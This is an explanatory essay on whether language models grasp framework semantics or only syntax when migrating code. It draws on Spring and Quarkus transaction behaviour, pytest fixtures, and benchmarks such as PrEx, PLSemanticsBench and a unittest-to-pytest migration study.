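# Do Language Models Understand the Frameworks They Migrate Code Between, or Only Their Syntax?

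## What a framework does beyond its syntax

Code migration means moving a working program to another framework, library, version or programming language while preserving what the program does. Companies migrate because business software tends to outlive the tools it was built with. The work is slow because the parts of a program depend on one another in undocumented ways. Programmers now give some of it to large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, including source code. The code these models produce usually looks right for the new framework but may not work there. Alves, Montandon and Hora (2026), in *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models*, are among the researchers who suspect that models reproduce a framework's familiar syntax without applying its underlying rules.

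A library is a collection of routines that a program calls when it needs them, for example to open a file or parse a date. Each routine does its job and returns control to the programmer's code. A framework reverses this arrangement. It starts the program, waits for something to happen, and calls the programmer's code at points the framework determines. *An Upside Down Library*, a short teaching text from Oregon State University, describes the reused code as "the controller", with the programmer's code below it. The older object-oriented frameworks the text describes call methods that the programmer has overridden, which means replaced with new versions. Newer frameworks also use names and annotations to find the code to call. In Java, annotations are labels beginning with @ that a programmer attaches to a class or method.

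Much of an application's behaviour therefore appears nowhere in its own code. A web application written in Spring, a widely used Java framework for business software, may contain no code that creates its main objects or opens a database transaction. In *SCARFBENCH*, Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues (2026) converted a Spring component that reads database records into a version for Jakarta EE, a family of Java standards for the same kind of software. The Spring component was a three-line interface, because Spring derives the database queries from it. The Jakarta version needed a fourteen-line class with handwritten queries, plus separate configuration files for things that Spring had configured automatically.

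Defaults are even harder to see. Quarkus, a newer Java framework built for fast start-up, lets an add-on supply a default object and withdraws it as soon as the application declares another of the same type, according to Quarkus' *cdi reference*. Adding one class can therefore change how unedited code elsewhere in the program behaves.

Rules like these make up a framework's semantics: what it creates, calls, converts or fills in by default at run time, and when. The surface form is the visible text, meaning the names, annotations, imports and layout. Two small examples show how far semantics and surface form can diverge.

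### A test that looks converted

Python has two main frameworks for testing programs: unittest, which comes with the language, and pytest, a separate package. Many tests need something ready before they start, such as a shopping cart to put things in. In unittest a programmer writes a class that inherits from `TestCase` and prepares the cart in a method named `setUp`:

```python
class TestCart(unittest.TestCase):
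    def setUp(self):
        self.cart = Cart()

    def test_starts_empty(self):
        self.assertEqual(len(self.cart.items), 0)
```

The framework runs `setUp` before every test. In pytest the usual equivalent is a fixture, a function that prepares something and hands it to any test that requests it:

```python
@pytest.fixture
def cart():
    return Cart()

def test_starts_empty(cart):
    assert len(cart.items) == 0
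```

No line of this code calls `cart()`. As pytest's *How to use fixtures* explains, pytest reads the names of the test's parameters, searches for fixtures with the same names, runs them and passes in what they return. Renaming the parameter to `basket` would therefore break the test, although in most Python code programmers can name parameters as they like.

Now suppose that somebody converts the test halfway:

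```python
class TestCart(unittest.TestCase):
    @pytest.fixture
    def cart(self):
        return Cart()

    def test_starts_empty(self, cart):
        assert len(cart.items) == 0
```

Each piece of this code is valid pytest, but the test fails with an error saying that the argument `cart` is missing. The class still inherits from `unittest.TestCase`, so unittest calls the method, and unittest doesn't supply fixtures. According to the pytest documentation, `TestCase` methods cannot receive fixtures as arguments because allowing it would probably interfere with running ordinary unittest suites. Deleting `unittest.TestCase` from the first line fixes the problem. Alternatively, the class can keep `unittest.TestCase` if the test drops its `cart` parameter and reads `self.cart` instead. The fixture then stores the cart on `self`, as `setUp` did, and is marked `autouse=True` so that pytest runs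 it even though the test doesn't request it.

Using `@pytest.fixture(scope="class")` can cause a less obvious failure. pytest then builds one cart for the whole class, whereas `setUp` built a new one for each test. If one test adds an item, a later test that expects an empty cart will fail, even though the body of each test may be correct. Both tests will pass if their order is reversed.

### One annotation, two behaviours

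The Java example concerns database transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all vanish, which is what a shop wants when it records an order and reduces its stock. Both Spring and Quarkus let a programmer ask for a transaction by writing `@Transactional` above a method:

```java
import jakarta.transaction.Transactional;

public class OrderService {

    public void importOrders(List<Order> orders) {
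        for (Order order : orders) {
            place(order);
        }
    }

    @Transactional
    public void place(Order order) {
        insertOrder(order);
        reduceStock(order);
    }
}
```

Each of the two helper methods sends one statement to the database. This `jakarta.transaction` annotation is standard in Quarkus, and Spring accepts it in place of its own. The class needs another annotation so that the framework will manage it (`@Service` in Spring, `@ApplicationScoped` in Quarkus), but the rest of the code can be identical.

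Suppose another object calls `importOrders`, and for one order `insertOrder` succeeds but `reduceStock` then throws a runtime exception. Quarkus rolls back the insert, while Spring, with its default settings, leaves the new order in the database.

The reason is how each framework runs its transaction code. Spring places a stand-in object, called a proxy, in front of the real one. A call from outside reaches the proxy, which opens a transaction, passes the call on, and then commits or undoes the changes. When `importOrders` calls `place`, however, the real object is calling its own method, so the call bypasses the proxy. Spring's *Using @Transactional* describes the annotation as "merely metadata" and states that such a call "does not lead to an actual transaction at runtime", even if the method is annotated. Quarkus instead builds the interception into a generated subclass of the programmer's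 class, so the object that calls its own method is already the intercepting one. The Quarkus reference has an example of the same kind, in which any call to the annotated method triggers the transaction.

On other points the two frameworks agree, and nothing in the text of the class marks which points those are:

| Situation | Spring, default settings | Quarkus, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Another object calls the annotated method | Transaction | Transaction |
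| The same object calls the annotated method | No transaction | Transaction |
| A runtime exception leaves the transaction | Changes undone | Changes undone |
| A checked exception (one that Java obliges callers to handle or declare) leaves it | Changes kept | Changes kept |
| The annotated method is private | No transaction | The build fails |

Small edits to the example change whether the two frameworks behave the same way. If `importOrders` carried the annotation too, both would run the whole import as one transaction, because the default setting makes the inner method join the transaction already open, according to Quarkus' transaction guide. If `place` were then set to `REQUIRES_NEW`, Quarkus would give each order its own transaction, but the setting would have no effect in Spring, which does not intercept the inner call.

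Quarkus is unusual in intercepting calls that an object makes to its own methods. Its developers describe this behaviour as non-standard because CDI, the Jakarta standard for how a framework creates and connects objects, does not define what should happen. Elsewhere in Jakarta, the lack of interception is "a well known limitation", according to CDI Specification Issues' *Support for "self" injection or intercepted self invocation*. Programmers used to Spring or older Jakarta code will therefore expect the wrong behaviour from Quarkus, and Quarkus programmers will make the opposite mistake in Spring. The mistake in Spring is common enough that the toolmaker JetBrains ships an automatic check for it, *@Transactional self-invocation method calls*.

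### What a migration has to keep

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, such as by renaming a method or splitting a long one in two. Pavuluri and colleagues treat a move between frameworks as a large refactoring and require the same behaviour preservation, meaning the new code must give the same observable results as the old.

"Observable" needs a careful definition because a migration changes a great deal on purpose. Companies often switch frameworks to get faster start-up or lower memory use, so those are meant to change. The class layout changes too, and with it the unit tests, which check single classes from the inside and are written for the old framework. Pavuluri and colleagues therefore compare behaviour at the application's outer edge: the web addresses it answers, the contents of its responses, what a user can do on its pages, which inputs it rejects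 and what it leaves in the database. Tests at that edge, called behavioural tests, can stay nearly the same whichever framework runs underneath. Some framework conventions do show at the edge, and the migration must keep them. For example, pages that the old application served under addresses containing `.xhtml` have to keep those addresses.

People migrating code usually want it to be idiomatic as well as correct. Idiomatic code uses the target framework's constructs as experienced users would. A transliteration goes line by line and keeps the old design in the new syntax. For example, it might replace unittest's assertion methods with pytest's plain `assert` but keep the class and its `setUp`. Transliterated code can run correctly, but the team still has to maintain the old design, which may be what they were trying to replace.

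### From "understanding" to things one can check

Asking whether a language model understands a framework can quickly lead to a dispute about minds. A narrower and more useful question is whether the model's code varies as the framework's rules require, including where the surface form gives no hint.

The clearest sign that a model understands a framework is that the program behaves the same after migration. Researchers check this by running the same behavioural tests on the old and new programs. A failure is informative, but a pass can mean little. In the example above, tests that import only valid orders don't reveal the difference between Spring and Quarkus; showing it requires a test in which the stock update fails. Because pytest runs most existing unittest suites unmodified, a model can also pass by changing almost nothing, which doesn't show whether it understands fixtures.

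So researchers also check whether the new code uses the target framework's constructs where they fit. A shared fixture fits when ten tests need the same database connection, but it is unnecessary for a test that needs no setup. A program can easily count constructs, but unnecessary uses raise the count as much as good ones. Judging fit takes a reader who knows the framework, and such readers can disagree.

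A framework's rule is a better test of understanding when it conflicts with the model's training prior, the expectation the model has drawn from patterns in its training data. When the two agree, correct code is weak evidence that the model applied the rule, because the prior could have produced the same code. A researcher might tell a model that a program will run on Quarkus, where an object's call to itself does start a transaction, and then see whether the model still moves `place` into a separate class, as Spring programmers do to get around the proxy. The extra class would do no harm and every behavioural test would pass, so only someone reading the code would notice that the model had followed Spring's rule instead of the Quarkus rule it was given.

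### Three explanations of the same failure

Suppose a model moves `OrderService` from Quarkus to Spring and leaves both methods unchanged. Partially recorded orders begin to accumulate in the database. The faulty code has three possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that the model does not understand Spring.

One explanation is that the model never learned Spring's rule, or learned a version that has since changed. Before version 6.0, Spring by default applied `@Transactional` only to public methods, but it now covers some non-public ones too. A model trained mainly on older code could consistently apply the old rule. The remedy in either case is to give the model the current rule.

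Missing context is a different problem. Spring has an alternative mode, AspectJ, which alters the compiled class itself and so does open a transaction when an object calls its own method. The project's configuration determines which mode is used, so even a model that knew Spring thoroughly could not tell from `OrderService` alone whether the call was safe. Similarly, Python projects often keep shared pytest fixtures in a file called `conftest.py`, and tests refer to them by name alone, so a model that knows pytest still can't tell what one project's file contains without seeing it. The remedy is to show the model the relevant file or to use a coding agent, a model that can open files, run commands and react to the results.

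A model may also be able to state the rule and have been given the files, yet write code that reflects neither. For example, it correctly answers whether the inner call starts a transaction in Spring, but leaves the call in place when converting a class. People do this too. In *It is beyond time to fix interception on self invocation*, a message to the mailing list of the CDI standard's developers, a programmer with several years' experience of enterprise Java admits to still forgetting the rule now and then and wasting hours working out why an annotation has no effect. Because the knowledge is already there in such cases, a well-timed reminder or a failing test would help more than further documentation.

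Running the code helps with some mistakes more than others. The half-converted pytest file produces an error message, which an agent can read and act on even if it didn't know the rule. The lost transaction produces no message until a stock update fails.

The faulty code looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires changing the model's input and checking whether the fault goes away. If stating the rule in the prompt fixes the code, the model may have lacked the rule, or it may have known the rule and needed a reminder. Asking the model about the rule beforehand can distinguish these two explanations.

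## Theory and laboratory tests of whether models follow the meaning of code

A model can apply a framework's rule only if it has learned the rule or just been given it, and some theorists doubt that text can teach such rules. Bender and Koller (2020) separated form, the observable text, from meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A language model learns by predicting text, so on this view it receives only form. Bender and Koller concluded that such a model cannot grasp meaning, however fluent its output.

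Bender and Koller supported this with a thought experiment about programming, which Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) recount in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A system reads any amount of source code and nothing else, then must learn to do the job of a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a machine can carry out. Bender and Koller thought this would be difficult and perhaps impossible, because the code shows how programmers write but contains no information about what a computer should do with it.

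The usual reply is that code repositories contain unit tests as well as programs, with lines such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, and programmers mostly write assertions that hold. A model trained on many examples of `x = 3` followed by `assert x == 3` might learn what assignment does.

### What assertions can teach

Merrill and colleagues asked whether assertions carry enough information even for an ideal learner. They imagined a system that can pick any two expressions and any context (the text before and after an expression), ask whether the two have the same value there, and always get the right answer. Real training data offers far less information, so this system sets an upper limit on what assertions could teach a language model.

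Merrill and colleagues write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. They count the system as having recovered the language's meaning if it can turn each expression into a representation, which may be just a number, from which a second procedure can always tell which expressions are equal:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true

The procedure μ builds the representations and can make any number of queries before it stops. The procedure δ compares two representations and has access to the context, but it cannot make queries.

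Assertions are enough when the language is what the paper calls strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Integer arithmetic is like this, since `2+6` is 8 in any sum. The proof is a short program. Given an expression, μ tests all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the expression, and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. μ stops at the same string for `2+6` and `5+3`, so they get the same number, and δ only has to check whether two numbers match.

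Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, because a variable can hold different values in different places. For the general case Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages based on Python, with programs of this shape:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M

print(leq())
```

In each program, `n` is an ordinary number written out in digits. `M` has a fixed value that differs from one language in the family to the next and may be infinite. To recover the meaning, the system must be able to tell whether `leq()` equals `True` for any `n`. But it can ask only finitely many questions, so there is a largest number it has tried. If every answer was "equal", `M` could be infinite or merely larger than that number. The system builds the same representation in both cases, so for some larger `n` it will be wrong in one of the two languages. No procedure can therefore recover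 the meaning of every language in the family.

How far the theorem applies to real models is debatable. It shows that context-dependent meaning can make a language's meaning impossible to learn, and framework code depends heavily on context. For example, `@Transactional` on the same method does different things under Spring and Quarkus. But the theorem covers only one specially built family of languages and demands exact answers for every program. A learner that was right for every `n` up to a billion would fail this standard but cause no trouble in practice. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason why models could never come to understand natural language, and thought scepticism about future models might be premature.

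### Looking inside a model trained on programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied this question experimentally with a model whose entire training text they controlled. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had no loops or conditions, only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

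The training text contained 500,000 randomly generated programs of six to ten commands. Before each program came five pairs of grids, which showed the grid before and after the program ran but not the steps in between. A model with 350 million parameters was trained from scratch on this text, only to predict the next token. At the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for new pairs of grids 92.4% of the time.

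A model could conceivably manage this by matching patterns in the text, so Jin and Rinard tested whether it also tracked the robot. While the model wrote a program, they recorded its internal activations after each command and ran the unfinished program to see where the robot would be. They then trained probes, small classifiers that each read one property from a model's activations, to predict which way the robot faced, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The strongest probe scored 82.3% across the three properties. During the second half of training, probe accuracy rose in step with the share of correct programs that the model wrote.

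The activations might still contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe, which Jin and Rinard trained on the robot's true positions, might have learned Karel's rules itself. To test this, they changed what the commands meant. The "flip" version swaps turning left and turning right. The "adversarial" version changes every command, so that `turnRight`, for example, moves the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the altered meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting positions from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another.

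| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the activations were better suited to Karel's real rules than to the invented ones. The drops in performance under flip were small, as expected, because in open space a flipped path is a mirror image of the true one. The gap also shrank as the probes got stronger, perhaps because a strong probe can do more of the interpreting itself.

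The result addresses only part of Bender and Koller's argument. The grids before and after each program serve as unit tests, and Bender and Koller had already conceded that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests. They added that this would require a "learner which has been equipped by its human developer" to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped this way and still learned some of the rules, though for a language with five commands and no variables.

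Some developers have since moved further from training on form alone by training models on records of what programs do when they run. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several such models and methods, including CWM, SemCoder, NExT and CodeI/O. The premise that models learn only from form no longer holds here, so whether these models follow the meaning of code has to be measured.

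### PrEx: do models follow rules they have just been given?

A model may know very well how ordinary code runs and still fail to set that knowledge aside when told that a symbol now means something else. A group at the University of Texas at Austin has built two tests of this. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer and simpler one, PrEx (Program Executability Prediction), in which a model must predict whether a program will run or stop with an error.

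The programs are in C\*, a small language that looks like C. It has integer variables, arithmetic, `if`, `while`, `break`, `continue` and `halt`, but no functions. Marinov and colleagues began with 491 valid programs. People adapted 162 from coding exercises, a language model translated 165 from C++, and a fuzzer, which generates random programs, produced 164. The median lengths of the three groups are 19, 106 and 786 lines, respectively.

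From each valid program they made five broken ones, each with a single fault:

- a `break` outside any loop
- a `continue` outside any loop
- a division by zero
- a modulo by zero (asking for the remainder after dividing by zero)
- a variable used before its declaration

This gave 2,946 programs, one sixth of them valid.

The prompt contains the grammar of C\*, a complete set of numbered rules for how programs run, and one program. Under one rule, dividing by zero stops the program with an error. The rules come in two notations. Small-step (S) rules each describe one tiny operation, while K rules cover more in a single step. The model must say whether the program succeeds and, if it fails, which rule it breaks. An answer is correct only if both parts are right, and random guessing scores 16 to 18%.

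Marinov and colleagues ran the test under three conditions. The first keeps the usual meanings of symbols. The second, KeywordSwap, swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, and `<` and `>` change places. The third, KeywordObf, replaces operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols such as stars and hearts. The rules in the prompt define the symbols in each condition, so a model that followed the rules would do equally well in all three.

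None did, although one came close under KeywordObf. These are some of the scores on the human-written programs with K rules:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B, writing out its reasoning | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, writing out its reasoning | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90% | 75% | 32% |
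| Ministral 3 3B, answering directly | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, answering directly | 45% | 22% | 6% |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, shows the influence of training priors most clearly. It scored 98% with symbols that had no history as C\* operators, but lost 22 points when the symbols were familiar and the rules contradicted their usual meaning. Neither ignorance of the rules nor an inability to use the notation can explain the loss, because the prompt contained the rules and the model could apply them to the unfamiliar symbols.

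Marinov and colleagues flag the row as an outlier, however. With S rules, the same model fell from 98% to 88% on new symbols. Across all the models, the median loss was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones.

Small models and models that answer without writing out their reasoning account for much of that difference. Several of them scored no better than random guessing with new symbols, so their performance on ordinary C\* seems to have depended on familiarity with C's operators. Size and written reasoning greatly improve a model's ability to look up an unfamiliar symbol in a list of rules. Ministral 3 14B rose from 32% to 91% on new symbols when it wrote out its reasoning, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped meanings.

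The models may handle the swapped rules worse than their scores of 77% or 81% suggest. Of the five faults, only division by zero directly involves an operator that KeywordSwap reassigns. The swap doesn't change `break`, `continue`, `%` or variable declarations. A division by zero is now written as, for example, `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to a reader who takes `*` as multiplication. Programs with this fault make up a sixth of the test, so a model that ignored the swapped rules and got everything else right would score about 83%. No model scored above 81% on the human-written programs. This is an inference from the test's design, and misread comparisons could also account for some of the loss. But Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

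Most scores were lower on longer programs. Under K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% on the fuzzer's programs with the usual meanings, 58% with swapped meanings and 68% with new symbols. Models also lost some points for clerical slips because the scoring was strict. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. More often the errors were substantive, and on the human-written programs DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's most common mistake was to say that a broken program was fine.

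Marinov and colleagues tested only open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families, none larger than 32 billion parameters. PrEx therefore does not show whether the strongest systems, including frontier closed models, make the same mistakes.

### PLSemanticsBench: working out the final values

The older benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, did include closed models. Thimmaiah and colleagues built it with the same language, notations and kinds of altered symbols. Its main task is harder than PrEx because the model must give the final value of every variable. Almost every operator affects the answer, so a model that reads `+` as addition when the rules define it as subtraction will nearly always be wrong.

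Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation, by asking them to match rules to plain-English descriptions. Most scored close to 100%. On the main task, with human-written programs and K rules, the scores were as follows:

| Model | No rules supplied | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its reasoning | 75% | 75% | 3% | 56% |
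| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Here swapping meanings hurts most models far more than introducing new symbols, the reverse of the median result in PrEx. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, which appears in both studies, scored 77% under the swap when five out of six faults did not involve the swapped operators, and 21% when almost every line did. Both scores are consistent with a model that mostly gives the operators their usual meanings.

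Written reasoning raised Llama's score from 29% to 75% under the usual meanings, but under swapped meanings the score stayed at 3 or 4% with or without it. Llama could calculate step by step, but apparently used ordinary arithmetic at each step.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, at 97% with K rules and 98% with S rules. So by 2025 at least one language model could override a very strong training prior when prompted to, though GPT-5-mini, from the same year, still lost about 20 points.

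The ability weakens as programs get longer. With swapped meanings and K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97% on human-written programs to 85% on the translated ones and 26% on the fuzzer's. Part of that drop comes from the difficulty of long programs, because the score on the fuzzer's programs also fell to 69% under the usual meanings. But swapping the meanings lowered it by a further 43 points, compared with 3 points on the short, human-written ones. A model may follow an unfamiliar rule for twenty lines but revert to the usual meaning over eight hundred.

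Another task in the benchmark requires a complete trace that lists every rule applied and every intermediate state in order. Only four of the eleven models produced a correct trace, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 35%. Swapping meanings didn't lower its trace score, so the obstacle in this task was probably the amount of exact bookkeeping.

### Same behaviour, different text

The Austin tests mostly change the meaning of the code but keep its appearance. One can also rewrite a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. A model that follows meaning should give the same answer for both versions.

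Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tried this in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* They gave models a Python function and an input and asked for the output. Then they altered the function in one of five ways:

- giving a variable a random name, such as `uoWIfiQc` for `sum`
- mirroring a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`
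- negating an `if` condition and exchanging its two branches
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- moving the last one or two rounds of a loop out of the loop and placing them after it

The functions came from two public benchmarks, LiveCodeBench with 479 programs and CRUXEval with 800. The first version of the study tested six open models of at most 8 billion parameters. The mutations hardly changed their overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of them, got 62% of the original LiveCodeBench programs right and between 55% and 62% after each kind of mutation. Across all six models and both benchmarks, no single mutation lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

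The models did not always get the same programs right, though. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder both failed on a short function after one variable was renamed from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, even with five rounds of feedback telling them to try again. If a program counts as solved when the model gets any version of it right, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on LiveCodeBench rises from 62% to 93%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska take this as evidence that predictions depend on syntax. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each extra version gives the model up to five more attempts.

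They also read the models' explanations for correct answers on LiveCodeBench. Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, reached 61% of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, compared with 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 16% for SemCoder, which is trained to describe what a program does as it runs. A correct prediction from a small general-purpose model is therefore poor evidence that it followed the code.

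A 2026 version of the study added three newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which scored 97.1% and 100% on the original LiveCodeBench programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that the top models lost up to 70 points on the mutated programs, and conclude that they remain fragile.

That figure is doubtful. The paper does not state how many programs each mutation could be applied to, and a program without a suitable loop has no last iteration to move. Under the loop mutation every model, weak or strong, fell to between about a quarter and a third of its starting score. Counting unsuitable programs as failures would produce such a uniform drop. In the earlier version, Qwen2.5-Coder lost only two points under the same mutation on LiveCodeBench.

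The share of programs that a model got right only in an altered form is more useful because it doesn't depend on that count in the same way, though extra attempts can still inflate it.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: original | LiveCodeBench: only when altered | CRUXEval: original | CRUXEval: only when altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 29.4% | 59.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 2.7% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
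| Gemini 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.8% | 15.5% |

The two frontier models were nearly perfect on LiveCodeBench, which left little room for any effect. On CRUXEval, Gemini 3 failed some functions at first but solved about two thirds of them when they were presented in another form, usually with a variable renamed, so its results still depended somewhat on the surface of the code.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also show a mistake GPT-5.2 made on a function that returns the largest product of any group of numbers in a list. Given the list −4, −5 and −4, GPT-5.2 answered 80 before doing the calculation. In the explanation that followed, it correctly calculated the product of all three numbers as −80, which contradicted its answer. When told it was wrong, it gave the correct answer, 20.

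### From toy languages to frameworks

In the Austin tests, the prompt contains every rule that matters, so a failure cannot come from a missing rule. But the tests don't measure whether models know the rules of Spring or pytest. People who ask a model to migrate code rarely paste in the framework's documentation, so the model has to recall the rules and which version they belong to.

C\* also lacks the feature that makes frameworks difficult. It has no functions, so nothing can call the programmer's code from outside, and everything that affects a program's behaviour is written in the program. The Karel experiment is similar, with one list of commands and one robot. By contrast, a migration may depend on a configuration file that the model hasn't opened or on an object that the framework creates without any visible call.

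Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that researchers have also written formal rules for C, Java and Python, so their method could extend to real languages. Frameworks would need more, because Java's rules don't define features such as Spring's transaction proxies. Spring's behaviour follows from Java's rules together with Spring's own very large source code, and someone would have to write a separate formal description of each framework, short enough to fit in a prompt.

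Swapped operators and framework rules also differ in how they conflict with training data. That data contains countless examples of `+` meaning addition and practically none of it meaning subtraction. For `@Transactional`, it probably includes both Spring's behaviour and Quarkus's, in unequal amounts, so a model may have already learned the right rule and need only to connect it with the right framework. That could make framework rules easier to follow than swapped operators. However, a prompt that redefines `+` makes the change explicit, whereas nothing signals the difference when an annotation behaves identically in most situations and differently in one.

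PrEx, PLSemanticsBench and the mutation study test whether a model can predict what code does without running it. A coding agent can run its tests instead, so it needs this ability less, except for faults that raise no error, such as the lost transaction in `OrderService`.

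## Moving Python tests from unittest to pytest

Alves and colleagues based their suspicion about familiar syntax on an experiment with real tests. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 convert 40 tests that developers of well-known open-source projects had already moved from unittest to pytest, then ran every converted test. A little over half of the runs failed, but most of the failures came from three of the seven projects, where the causes may have little to do with whether a model understands pytest.

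### Where the tests came from

*TestMigrationsInPy* (Alves and Hora, 2026) is a dataset of 923 migrations from unittest to pytest, each with the code before and after. Alves and Hora used a program to search the histories of 100 of the most popular Python projects for commits (saved sets of changes) that removed unittest code and added its pytest equivalent. The program found 690 such commits in 37 projects. Alves and Hora then went through these by hand and extracted only the changes that swapped one framework for the other and did nothing else.

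Some migrations are nearly mechanical. In Saleor, an online-shop platform, the developers replaced `self.assertEquals(func, oauth_callback)` with `assert func is oauth_callback`. Others need some design. Dash, a tool for building web dashboards, had a `setUp` method that cleared certain environment variables before each test. Its developers turned the method into a fixture called `empty_environ`. One converted test names that fixture as a parameter but never uses it in its body. Without the parameter, which looks like a leftover, the test would run with whatever variables earlier tests had set. In pyvim, a text editor, the developers split one `setUp` into four fixtures.

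Alves and Hora also tried GPT-4o on the dataset informally. They found that it could speed up migration but made small mistakes, particularly with fixtures.

### The 480 runs

For the full experiment, Alves and colleagues classed 30 of the 40 migrations as simple, meaning that they involved only assertions and checks for expected errors. They classed the other 10 as complex because these involved fixtures, mocks (stand-ins for real objects), integration with other components, or input and output. Each model converted each test under three kinds of prompt:

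- zero-shot, a plain request to adapt the test to pytest
- one-shot, which adds one worked example of a migration
- chain-of-thought, which takes the model through the migration in steps

They also tried two temperatures, 0 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. With two models and three prompts, this made 12 runs per test and 480 in all. The models saw only the test code, not the rest of the project, and could not run what they wrote.

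The converted test passed in 233 of 480 runs (48.5%). Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 124 of its 240 runs and GPT-4o in 109. Simple migrations passed in 185 of 360 runs (51%) and complex ones in 48 of 120 (40%). Temperature made almost no difference. The choice of prompt made little difference, with 78 of 160 runs passing for zero-shot, 74 for one-shot and 81 for chain-of-thought.

The 480 runs provide much less evidence than 480 independent runs would, because the models often repeated their answers. In 348 runs, the output was identical to that of another run on the same test. Fifteen of the 40 tests passed all 12 times and 17 failed all 12 times, so only eight gave mixed results.

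Alves and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a project's code that runs during its tests. It was unchanged in every successful case, and they take this to mean that the conversions preserved the tests' behaviour. This is weak evidence, since coverage records which lines ran, not what the test checked. A converted test that lost half its assertions would still pass and could leave coverage unchanged. A stronger check would be to break the project's code on purpose and see whether the converted test fails.

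### Seven projects, seven ways to fail

The results vary far more between projects than between models or prompts:

| Project | Simple tests | Complex tests | Runs passed | What went wrong in the failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | 13 | 1 | 167 of 168 | Invalid syntax |
| HTTPie | 1 | 1 | 20 of 24 | Missing fixture, client or variable |
| beets | 1 | 3 | 30 of 48 | Added, removed or renamed parameters |
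| Cookiecutter | 1 | 2 | 16 of 36 | Test no longer fitted the structure around it |
| redis-py | 13 | 0 | 0 of 156 | `TypeError` |
| Airflow | 0 | 3 | 0 of 36 | Invalid syntax |
| Ray | 1 | 0 | 0 of 12 | Failed assertion |

Ansible and redis-py each supplied 13 simple tests. One project scored 99% and the other zero, so the label "simple" predicted very little. Alves and colleagues sorted the failures into six classes, but nearly all the classes occur in only one project each. The classes therefore reflect seven codebases more than general tendencies of the models.

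All 204 runs on Redis-py, Airflow and Ray failed. Redis-py's 13 simple tests and Ray's one account for 14 × 12 = 168 simple runs, and Airflow's three complex tests account for 3 × 12 = 36 complex runs. Excluding these projects leaves 360 − 168 = 192 simple runs and 120 − 36 = 84 complex runs, with the same number of successes.

| | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven projects | 185 of 360 (51%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 233 of 480 (49%) |
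| Without redis-py, Airflow and Ray | 185 of 192 (96%) | 48 of 84 (57%) | 233 of 276 (84%) |

The second row shows how much the headline figure depends on three projects. It is not a corrected result, because dropping projects after seeing them fail can only raise the average. One could just as easily drop Ansible and report a success rate of 21% (66 of 312). The gap between simple and complex tests also grows from 11 points to 39 in the second row, but the complex figure there rests on only seven tests.

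Excluding a project would be reasonable if there were evidence that no model could have succeeded on it, whatever it knew about pytest. That evidence is fairly good for Airflow, weak for Ray and unclear for redis-py.

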